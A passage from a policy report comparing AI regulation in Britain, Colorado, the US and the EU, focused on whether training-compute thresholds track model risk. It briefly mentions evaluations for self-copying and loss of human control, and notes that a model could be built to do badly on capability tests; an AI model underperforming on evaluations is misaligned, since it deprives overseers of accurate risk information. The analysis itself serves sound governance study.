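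The government proposed a partial remedy in October, through a bill on the cybersecurity of essential services such as energy and drinking water. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a new clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refused. The clause could cover a developer if an energy company or data centre used its model, because the developer might then count as a critical supplier. The trigger is therefore the context of use, in keeping with the white paper. But a popular general-purpose model is likely to have a customer in energy somewhere, so the clause could cover most leading models, and officials would have to choose among them. Smith objects to this breadth of discretion and to how little time Parliament had to examine it.

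Prime Minister Andy Burnham acknowledged on 30 November that the cybersecurity bill does not fully deal with AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He wants the G20 countries to agree on common safeguards at their November 2027 summit and indicated that this should come before a national AI law. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the bill was due back in the House of Lords on 7 December.

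On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law and compulsory independent testing before release. He fears that developers would respond by withholding their best models from Britain (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also worry that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

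Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Smith treats this as a reason to be wary of the new clause. However, the UK had no AI law when it saw those delays and missing releases. If the two markets are otherwise similar, the EU's much heavier regulation accounts for a difference of about four percentage points. That reduction in access matters, particularly if the missing models are the ones that find software flaws, but it is far from a total loss of access. A small country acting alone might fare worse than the EU, since companies could more easily give up its market.

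### Colorado's 2024 Act

Colorado's legislature passed its AI Act in May 2024. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes it as modelled on the EU's framework, but with a narrower conception of risk. The Act mainly targeted *algorithmic discrimination*, in which an AI system unlawfully disadvantages people because of a characteristic such as race, age or disability.

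The Act covered any AI system that made a *consequential decision* or was a substantial factor in one. A decision was consequential if it had a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on the cost or terms of these. The Act would have covered software that rejected a mortgage application or produced a score that a loan officer relied on, but not a chatbot that answered questions about a bank branch's opening hours.

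Developers and deployers both had a *duty of care*, which required reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. The Act presumed that certain uses were risky, but it also presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it followed the Act's detailed requirements. The state's attorney general would have had to show otherwise.

A deployer had to run a risk-management programme and complete an *impact assessment* every year and after any substantial change to the system. The assessment described the system's purpose, data, performance and risk of discrimination. The deployer also had to tell people that it was using AI and give reasons for an unfavourable decision. People could correct wrong data and appeal the decision, with human review where feasible. Penalties could reach $20,000 per violation.

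Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees did not need the programme or the impact assessments, as long as they used the system as its developer intended and did not train it on their own data. They still owed a duty of care and had to give people notices, reasons and appeals.

This exemption relied on headcount, which is a poor guide to how much harm a deployment could do. A chain of dental surgeries with 60 staff that used software to rank CVs when hiring five people a year would have needed a risk-management programme and annual assessments. A property manager with 20 staff that used software to screen 5,000 prospective tenants a year would have needed neither, although a biased tool could have kept hundreds of people out of housing. The exemption does make sense as a way to limit the burden on small firms, which have fewer people to do the work.

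The Act also made many deployers assess the same product. If 1,000 employers use one hiring tool and each spends $5,000 on an assessment, they spend $5 million in total, much of it on repeating each other's work, whereas the developer might test the tool thoroughly for $200,000. Developers had to supply information for these assessments, which would have reduced the repetition. Some of the risk also depends on the employer, because a tool that works well for nurses may be unfair to warehouse staff. That risk has to be assessed for each employer, but 1,000 full assessments are hard to justify.

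### Delay and repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts what followed. Legislators failed to agree on changes in the regular 2025 session, and in a special session that year they agreed only to postpone the Act to June 2026. Polis set up a working group in October. The group released a proposal in March 2026, which the legislature adopted almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). Meanwhile, Elon Musk's xAI had challenged the original Act in court, and a federal magistrate judge suspended its enforcement in April. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

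Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that technology companies said the Act would lead firms to avoid doing business in Colorado. Byte Back (2026) mentions the burden on local businesses that adopt AI and their uncertainty about how to comply. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, but Consumer Finance Monitor says many people feared that private lawyers would look for ambiguities to exploit in lawsuits. Polis had objected in 2024 that the Act regulated discriminatory results regardless of intent and that its compliance regime was complex.

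All of these were predictions. The Act never applied to anyone, so nobody can say how many firms would have left the state or how much discrimination it would have prevented. The objection about small deployers is still persuasive, because it follows from the text of the Act. The threat to leave is weaker, because a company that sells hiring software nationally could keep its Colorado customers by supplying one set of documents, and might need something similar for Europe anyway.

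The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps duties of transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The maximum penalty is still $20,000. Byte Back calls the new approach far narrower, while Morrison Foerster (2026) says it still applies broadly to AI in consequential decisions. Both descriptions are fair, since the legislature reduced companies' duties much more than the range of decisions covered. Companies may save less than these changes suggest. Goodwin expects businesses to keep using AI governance frameworks, both to explain decisions to consumers and to show reasonable care if someone sues.

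Defenders of the original Act start with the stakes for the people affected. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, stresses that the Act dealt with access to jobs, health care, education and housing. Discrimination in these areas was already illegal, but an applicant rejected by software seldom has any evidence of it. An annual assessment would have produced that evidence before anyone complained. This is a good argument for testing the tools, and it would also have supported a version of the Act that required developers to do most of the testing.

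### Who notices the harm

Britain's approach avoids nearly all the needless duties that critics of Colorado's law complained about. Its errors are mostly false negatives, which are harder to count because unreported harms go unrecorded. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both Houses of Parliament, says that people often don't know AI is affecting them. Its examples include software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. A worker who doesn't know the software exists is unlikely to complain about it to the ICO.

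The committee also found that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI, and that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to spot the risks. It wants a dedicated AI law and a new regulator, with duties that increase with the risk. Staffing is another weakness. In 2024 the government offered regulators £10 million to build their AI expertise. Split equally among a dozen regulators, that would be little more than £800,000 each, enough to fund a small team for a year or two.

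The government replies that specialist regulators already know their fields. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports that Reynolds defended the system on these grounds, and the official response to the human rights committee also emphasised existing regulators. The argument is strong for medicine, because the medicines regulator understands clinical evidence better than a new AI agency would, and AI that misreads scans is mainly a medical problem. It is weaker for hiring, where several bodies share responsibility and none of them approves the software before an employer buys it. It fails for a general-purpose model whose dangers arise before anyone has put it to a particular use.

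Rules for ordinary uses could be improved by following Colorado's replacement law and requiring employers to tell applicants when software influenced a decision and explain the result. This costs far less than an annual impact assessment and gives applicants a basis for complaint. British data-protection law provides its strongest rights of this kind when a decision involves no meaningful human review. A manager's token glance at the ranking doesn't count, but a rejected applicant can't see how closely the manager looked, so an employer that wrongly claims real oversight may go unchallenged.

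## The 2023 US reporting threshold and whether training compute tracks risk

In October 2023, seven months after the British white paper, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Part of it applied to AI models based on how much computation was used to train them, regardless of what people later did with them. The order lasted less than fifteen months, but it is still the best example of a scale threshold with light duties attached, and it prompted a detailed argument about whether training compute is a useful indicator of risk.

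### What the order required

The White House's *EO 14110* told the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing, or planning to develop, "dual-use foundation models". A proposed Commerce Department rule in the Federal Register (2024) repeats the order's definition. It covers general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that do well, or could easily be modified to do well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Nobody can apply that definition to a model that doesn't exist yet, so the order also set thresholds for training compute. Until Commerce set other conditions, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA or proteins.

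A company above the threshold had to report what training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who held the model's parameters and how it guarded them against theft. Finally, it had to report the results of its red-team tests and what it had done in response. Until official testing guidance existed, these results included any tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence events, or copy itself.

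Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would take 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Officials would have learned from these reports which owners could train such a model quickly, including those that had announced no plans to do so.

None of these provisions stopped anyone from training or releasing a model. Commerce sent out a compulsory survey in January 2024, and in September it proposed quarterly reports, with 30 days to answer follow-up questions. It expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or $67,000 if an hour of staff time costs $200. The computation for a model at 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $70 million at 2024 prices,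 so reporting would have added about a tenth of one percent. A European startup could pay several times $67,000 for the quality management system its hiring software needs.

The true burden was probably greater. A company that must report its safety tests has a strong reason to run some, and Commerce described the information as extremely sensitive, so a leak could have done more damage than the paperwork. The law firm Hinckley Allen's *Executive branch continues to take steps to regulate AI* also warned that companies risked civil and criminal penalties if they failed to comply. Even so, covering a harmless model unnecessarily would have placed very little burden on its developer.

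Correctly identifying a dangerous model would not have achieved much by itself either. Even if a report showed that a model could help build a weapon, these provisions gave officials no power to block its release. The reports' value depended on how the government used them, and it had little time to do so. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, when Commerce's rule was still a proposal.

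### The case for measuring compute

The fullest defence of such thresholds comes from two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the best available way to pick out general-purpose models for closer examination. They give six reasons:

- Compute tracks risk. Models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it fails in a job that people rely on it to do.
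- Developers can measure it cheaply.
- It is hard to evade, because a developer that trains with less compute generally gets a weaker model.
- Developers can estimate it before training starts, in time to protect the parameters from theft.
- Outsiders can verify it. A cloud company can see how much computation a customer uses without seeing the customer's data or designs.
- It tracks cost, so a high enough threshold leaves startups and university researchers alone.

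Some of these are less secure than others. A cloud company can verify a developer's training compute if the developer rents its computers, but several of the largest developers own theirs. People without legal powers often can't find out how much compute was used. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, plots test scores against compute but leaves out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch had no compute estimates for them. The link between compute and cost also weakens over time. Heim and Koessler report that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run that costs $70 million costs $7 million seven years later, and many more organisations can afford it.

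They also compared compute with the alternatives. The table gives their ratings for four measures, which are first-pass judgements and not measurements.

| Measure | Link to risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | Known before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |
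| Estimates of risk | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

Capability evaluations track risk better than compute does, but a company can choose tests that make its model look less dangerous or build the model to do badly on them. The number of users doesn't measure the risk from a model that someone steals before release.

Heim and Koessler conclude from this comparison that the cruder a proxy is, the lighter and less final the duties attached to it should be. Compute is a crude proxy, so crossing a compute threshold should require a company to notify the government, test the model and perhaps take temporary precautions, which it can drop if the tests show that they are unnecessary. The test results should then determine the lasting safeguards. Heim and Koessler make an exception for thresholds so high that only a few rich companies exceed them.

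The order followed this principle closely, whereas the EU attached heavier duties to a threshold ten times lower. In the invented market of 200 models at the start of this report, the scale threshold covered 32 harmless models, and duties costing $5 million per model wasted $160 million on them. A reporting requirement costing $67,000 per model would waste about $2 million, but reporting alone, unlike the duties in that example, does not prevent harm.

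Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that if governments dropped the threshold and tested models for danger directly, without some first filter, every new model would need expensive tests, including thousands that foreseeably pose no such danger. OpenAI or Google could afford the tests, but many startups couldn't.

### Three links between compute and harm

Heim and Koessler concede that compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk. It correlates with a quantity called loss, loss correlates with capability, and capability correlates with risk. Each step loses information. Suppose every correlation in the chain were 0.8, and each quantity depended only on the one before it. The correlation between compute and risk would then be

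$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 0.51,$$

and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

*Loss* measures how badly a model predicts text, usually one word or piece of a word at a time. Researchers have found that it falls smoothly as training compute rises, along a curve known as a scaling law. In its simplest form, the law is

$$L \propto C^{-\alpha},$$

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute and α is a small number estimated from past models. If α is 0.05, close to what early work on language models found, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. This is the strongest link in the chain. But it holds only for a particular architecture and training method, with data of similar quality. A better method lowers the whole curve, and a fixed threshold then corresponds to a more capable model than it did when lawmakers chose it.

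The link from loss to capability is weaker. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, but a regulator cares about particular skills, such as planning a cyberattack. Some skills improve steadily with scale, while others jump or get worse for a while. Some of the jumps come from how people score tests. Suppose a test gives credit only if a model gets all ten steps of a task right. Raising the model's accuracy on each step from 80% to 95% then raises its success rate on the whole task from 11% to 60%.

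*Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) cites an analysis by Lourie and colleagues, which found that only 39% of 46 tasks improved predictably with scale. The rest showed irregular trends, reversed trends or no trend.

How much risk a model's capabilities create depends mainly on what people do. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers break in and helps defenders repair their systems, so its effect on risk depends on who uses it first, how quickly they can act, how many people want to cause harm, and how well institutions cope with an attack. More capable models may also cause fewer accidents, because they make fewer mistakes and are harder to trick, and Heim and Koessler say there are no data to show which effect is larger. Safeguards also affect risk, but a compute threshold treats two models with equal training compute identically even if only one has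 learned to refuse dangerous requests.

This seems the weakest link, and replacing compute with capability tests would not fix it. Even a perfect test of whether a model can find software flaws would remove the uncertainty in the first two links but not the uncertainty about attackers and defenders.

### Hooker's critique and the reply

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere in 2024, thinks these weaknesses make compute thresholds unworkable in their present form. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and performance is changing too fast for a fixed threshold to work.

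Her most striking evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat the older Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

These comparisons exaggerate the effect, because they count parameters and the law counts training compute. Falcon had about twenty times as many parameters as Meta's small model, but Meta trained on about four times as much text, so Falcon used only about five times as much compute. Falcon still performed worse, which supports a weaker version of Hooker's point. However, both models were trained with well below 10²⁵ operations, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the same thing happens among the largest models.

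Her objection about forecasting is harder to answer. No government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. To do so, it would have to predict which dangerous abilities appear at which scale, and researchers are bad at such predictions. Many scaling laws rest on fewer than 100 models, and lawmakers need to extrapolate further into the future than the data support. There are exceptions, such as the ability to write code, which has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute.

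Hooker also objects that a single number treats different kinds of model unequally. Models for code and biology need less compute than general language models, so a general threshold tends to miss them. A multilingual model needs extra compute for each language, so it may cross the threshold because it is useful to more people.

When Hooker wrote, no deployed model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold. The Commerce Department also said the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Hooker worries that such a threshold serves no practical purpose and draws scarce government staff away from models that already cause harm.

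Heim and Koessler, who published soon afterwards, reply that her essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. They say the US threshold was meant to catch future models, which may have abilities that nobody has seen before. A warning system is not defective because no model has met its threshold yet, and it imposes almost no burden until one does. Models were also likely to reach this threshold soon. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* forecast in 2024 that the largest models would pass 10²⁶ that year if training compute kept growing fourfold annually.

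Their answer on small models is that efficiency improves gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust the threshold. But they admit that it is unclear whether to lower it, because better training methods make smaller models dangerous, or raise it, because those methods and cheaper chips bring startups and universities above it.

Defenders of the threshold have a weaker answer on forecasting. They accept that nobody knows how risky a model at a given scale will be, and treat this as a reason to collect information. That is enough to justify 333 hours of reporting, but not a duty that costs millions. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what a company above the threshold has to do. Hooker is right that 10²⁶ has no scientific basis as a boundary between safe and dangerous models, but the order's reporting requirement didn't depend on such a boundary.

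She proposes a moving threshold, with regulators examining the top 5–10% of models each year on an index that combines several measures of risk. This would give new government testing teams a steady supply of work and would cover models already in use. But it would flag the same share of models each year, whether none were dangerous or a third were. Developers also couldn't know before training whether a model would rank that high, so the index would be a poor trigger for security precautions that must start when training does.

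### What newer data show

In the best recent evidence, the link between compute and capability differs between the largest models and the rest. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Training compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores, and 45% among models from major developers.

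Compute has a strong average effect. The study estimates that ten times as much of it would raise a typical model's score from 50% to about 69%. But after allowing for release date and developer, it also found a 41-fold gap in compute efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles. An efficient model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore match an inefficient one trained with 10²⁶, which is a serious problem for ranking models by compute.

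Training compute tracks capability much better at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of the top-scoring models to their large training compute, which suggests that the most capable model at any time will probably be among those trained with the most compute. However, the figure comes from breaking down the scores of the best models in different periods, so it does not mean that compute can rank this year's leading models against each other.

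The same study found that efficiency gains spread quickly. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell by a factor of 50 over the period. So a compute threshold is reasonably good at catching a new ability when it first appears, but gets worse as other developers learn to reproduce that ability with less compute. This is acceptable for a regulator that wants early warning, but not for one that wants to keep an ability away from criminals.

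These data make compute look like a slightly better proxy for risk than it is now, because most of them predate a change in how developers train models. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, says that when the EU drafted its law, the initial stage of training on large amounts of text took 90–99% of total training compute. Training models to reason in steps comes later and used to add little, but the compute used for it has been growing about tenfold every three to five months. Heim and Koessler's advice that regulators count only the initial stage, because later stages usually added around 1%, therefore no longer looks sound. Distillation and inference compute weaken the proxy further, because they can improve a model without adding to its own training total.

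Epoch AI still expects new capabilities to come from the developers that spend the most on compute, and considers the compute figure useful for choosing which models to examine. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper about regulating what happens after training, also keeps compute thresholds as a preliminary screen and calls them necessary but not sufficient.

There is much less evidence about dangerous capabilities, because these studies used exam questions and mathematics problems. One reason to think the results carry over is that models' abilities tend to be correlated. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between models' scores on pairs of tests, and 0.68 when the two tests came from different categories. A model that is unusually good at mathematics and general knowledge is therefore likely to be good at finding software flaws too.

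There are also reasons for caution about using training compute to judge risk. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with a difficult mathematics test, the efficiency gap grew from 41-fold to 186-fold, possibly because some developers had trained specifically for mathematics. Someone could do the same for hacking. Brundage and colleagues add that a system trained on unusual data might be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general tests.

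The US government has since decided to measure one dangerous capability directly. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026. The order directs agencies to identify "covered frontier models" through classified tests of their cyber capabilities, and asks companies to give the government up to 30 days of access to a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. These tests should track the risk of cyberattacks far better than compute does, but the 2023 order placed a firmer duty on developers. Participation is now voluntary, so the tests will miss a dangerous model if its developer refuses to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline.

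### Whether scale works better within biology

The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ to try to cover models that are specialised and comparatively small. If a threshold applies to one field and all the models in it learn from similar data, comparing their compute means comparing similar models, so Hooker's objection about different kinds of model is much weaker. Heim and Koessler say such a threshold requires that scaling laws hold in the field and that the number of organisations above it be manageable.

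Biology partly meets the first condition. A protein language model works much like an ordinary language model, but is trained on the amino acid sequences of proteins. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) reports that the loss of these models closely follows a power law, and that larger models perform better. So the link between compute and loss looks about as good for proteins as for text.

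The link between loss and useful ability is less certain. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* examines the prediction of protein fitness, meaning how well a variant of a protein does its job. It reports that no comprehensive study was known of how scaling laws apply to this task as training data grow. Heim and Koessler add that specialised tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, depend much more on the quality of their data than general models do. The danger also depends on what the data contain. The order would have treated a model trained on plant enzymes the same as one trained with equal compute on viruses that infect humans.

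The second condition is harder to meet. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10²³ operations cost about $70,000, which a university laboratory could afford. If reporting also took the laboratory 333 hours, it would cost about as much as the computation. Commerce planned a separate survey for biological models and might have made it shorter, but a false positive could still be a real burden for a small laboratory, even though it would be trivial for OpenAI.

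Models exceeded the biological threshold almost immediately. Hooker notes that the protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six, and that many others were within a factor of ten of it. She sees no sign that these models were decidedly riskier than earlier ones. If she is right, the threshold produced false positives from the start.

The special threshold was also easy to avoid, because it covered only models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ operations and 40% of its data are biological. If the compute divides in the same proportion, the developer has spent 4 × 10²⁴ operations on biology, forty times the special threshold. The developer still would not have had to report the model, because it counts as general-purpose and used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Hooker names two existing models, Galactica-120B and a version of Llama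 adapted for proteins, that can work with biological sequences although they were not trained primarily on them.

Limiting a threshold to biological models makes their compute easier to compare but doesn't make it a good guide to biological danger. A better rule would require reporting when the training data include sequences from dangerous pathogens, and use compute only to exempt small projects. Developers know what data and how much compute they plan to use before training begins. This rule would be harder to enforce from outside, however, because a cloud company can count a customer's operations without knowing whether the data describe plants or viruses.

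## The EU's presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to do so. The rest of the Act mostly classifies products by what they are for.

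### Why a law about uses gained rules for models

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, when most AI products performed a single task. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, while Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the text. Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, describes in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) how the negotiators then turned to "foundation models", the large models behind such products, and how the subject nearly derailed the Act.

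Annex III was little help with a model that can draft a contract, coach a student or write malware. Legislators could have listed dangerous capabilities instead, but nobody knew what to include. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities only once it is on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) likewise state that it is infeasible to list the capabilities and tasks that make a model general-purpose.

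France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models in a joint paper in November 2023. They argued that the risks came from applications of AI rather than the technology itself. They wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct and to publish a description of each model, with no penalties at first. France and Germany also had companies to protect, since Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg were building models.

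Like Britain's preference for regulating AI by context, this approach works better for hiring software than for a flaw in a model that every product built on it inherits. If a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, a thousand products built on it may be able to as well, and the developer can fix the flaw once in the model.

Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. Providers of general-purpose models would have to meet documentation and copyright requirements, with some exemptions for open-source models, while only the most capable models would need testing and risk management. The three governments got part of what they wanted, because developers can comply by following a code of practice, though the code is backed by fines.

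### How a model gets systemic-risk status

The Act classes the most capable general-purpose models as models with *systemic risk*. This means a risk specific to such models that could significantly affect the EU market, either through a model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The harm must also be able to spread through products built on the model. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), the Commission presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has these capabilities.

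The definition is relative but the number is fixed, so the two drift apart as developers train larger models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, at five times the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok-3, released in February 2025, which is 46 times the threshold. The median scenario in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has the largest training run growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the multiple in February 2028 would be

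$$46 \times 4.6^3 \approx 4{,}500.$$

A model just above the threshold would then be far less capable than the most advanced models, yet the Commission would still presume that it matched them.

Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will (the full text is on the European Commission's *Article 52* page). Developers reserve their chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins. In the notification, the provider gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how it made the estimate.

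The Commission can also designate individual models as posing systemic risk, even below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The Commission also considers the number of users, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered businesses there have access to it. Carey objects that the annex leaves unclear whether officials must consider every criterion, or how to weigh them against each other.

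Designation is slow, as case-by-case assessment usually is. The provider's duties start only when the Commission informs it of the decision, whereas a provider whose model crosses the compute threshold has them immediately.

### Rebutting the presumption

A provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Suppose a European company plans a model for the Nordic languages that will take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and expects it to do much worse than the leading models at mathematics and programming. The procedure would go like this:

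1. Before the main training run, the company estimates the compute and sees that it will cross the threshold. It has two weeks to notify the Commission.
2. With the notification, it sends forecasts of the model's test scores, extrapolated from smaller models, and details such as the architecture and training data.
3. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at that time. It takes into account how far the compute exceeds the threshold.
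4. If officials intend to refuse, they must send a draft decision and let the company respond.
5. If they accept, the duties end when the company hears of the decision. It must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for example if further training makes the model much better at programming.

The duties apply to the company while it waits for a decision, and Article 52 sets no deadline for one. The company also bears the burden of proof. The European Commission will look for well-supported arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption.

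A company whose model barely exceeds the threshold and is plainly not among the most advanced has a reasonable chance of rebutting the presumption, but the developer of a leading model has almost no chance. It would have to show that the model poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities, and the Commission won't count safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. That seems right, because if safeguards could take a model out of the category, the developer would no longer have a legal duty to maintain them.

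The timing of the rebuttal is harder to defend. A provider has to make its case with the notification, often before the model exists, so it must rely on uncertain forecasts. A model that is among the best at notification can also be mediocre two years later. A provider whose model the Commission designated individually can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52 has no equivalent for models that crossed the compute threshold, so they seem to keep their status as they age.

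No provider is publicly known to have tried to rebut the presumption. One likely reason is that most developers above the threshold in 2025 were large companies that already tested their models and had little to gain from a rebuttal. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, so outsiders might notice a successful rebuttal only because a model was missing from the list.

### What the duties require

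Article 55, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, gives the provider of a systemic-risk model four duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including red-teaming
- assess and reduce the systemic risks that could come from its development, release or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models
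- protect the model and the computers that hold it from cyberattacks

The duties last for the model's whole life and also apply to open-weight models. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping a model inside the company doesn't necessarily avoid them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. Otherwise, a company could avoid the duties by running its business on a powerful model without ever releasing it.

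The second duty is to assess the model's risks, so crossing the threshold leads to an individual assessment. Safeguards should then be proportionate to those risks. If the Nordic company failed to rebut the presumption, it would have to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the tests found nothing, it would have little to mitigate and would mostly be paying for testing and security.

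Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that follow its safety chapter examine four risks in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and large-scale manipulation of people. A company estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, compares the result with limits it set in advance, and adds safeguards if needed. It sends the AI Office a report before releasing the model.

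The code also requires tests by outside experts, unless the company can't find qualified ones or the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second exception reduces the burden of false positives, because a developer's smaller models can benefit from work on its largest. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

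Heim and Koessler advised attaching light, provisional duties to a crude proxy and letting test results determine the lasting ones. The EU follows this advice for safeguards but not for the other duties. A developer whose tests find nothing alarming must still keep reassessing the model, report incidents and maintain the model's security.

### How many models exceed the threshold

Published counts of models above the threshold differ. Carey gives about 25 for 2025, and Kumar and Manning give about 30 for April of that year. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models from 12 developers, of which only Mistral was European. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule them out.

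The counts are uncertain because many developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI often has to infer it from test scores, and these estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Of the 25 listed models that have a numerical estimate, 12 are within a factor of 2.2 of the threshold. When Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it knew, the method wrongly put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and a version of Meta's Llama 3 above 10²⁵. The Commission can ask a developer for the true number, but it would face the same uncertainty when trying to spot a developer that had failed to notify it.

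The duties do not yet apply to some of the 33 models. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and may retire some of those models before then. A few of the 33 may never have been on sale in the EU.

Most of the 33 are false positives by the Act's own definition, because newer models are more capable. It is less clear whether they are false positives in terms of harm. People have used GPT-4, which took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, since March 2023 without any known catastrophe. This suggests that the full set of duties is unnecessary for a model of GPT-4's ability. But a developer that uses the same compute today gets a more capable model, so GPT-4's record is weak evidence about the safety of new models trained with that much compute.

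Kumar and Manning forecast that the number of covered models will grow quickly. They first projected that the total computation devoted to AI worldwide will grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that developers would use 40% of this computation to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided that amount among large and small models in the proportions that developers had used from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for 90% of all training compute.

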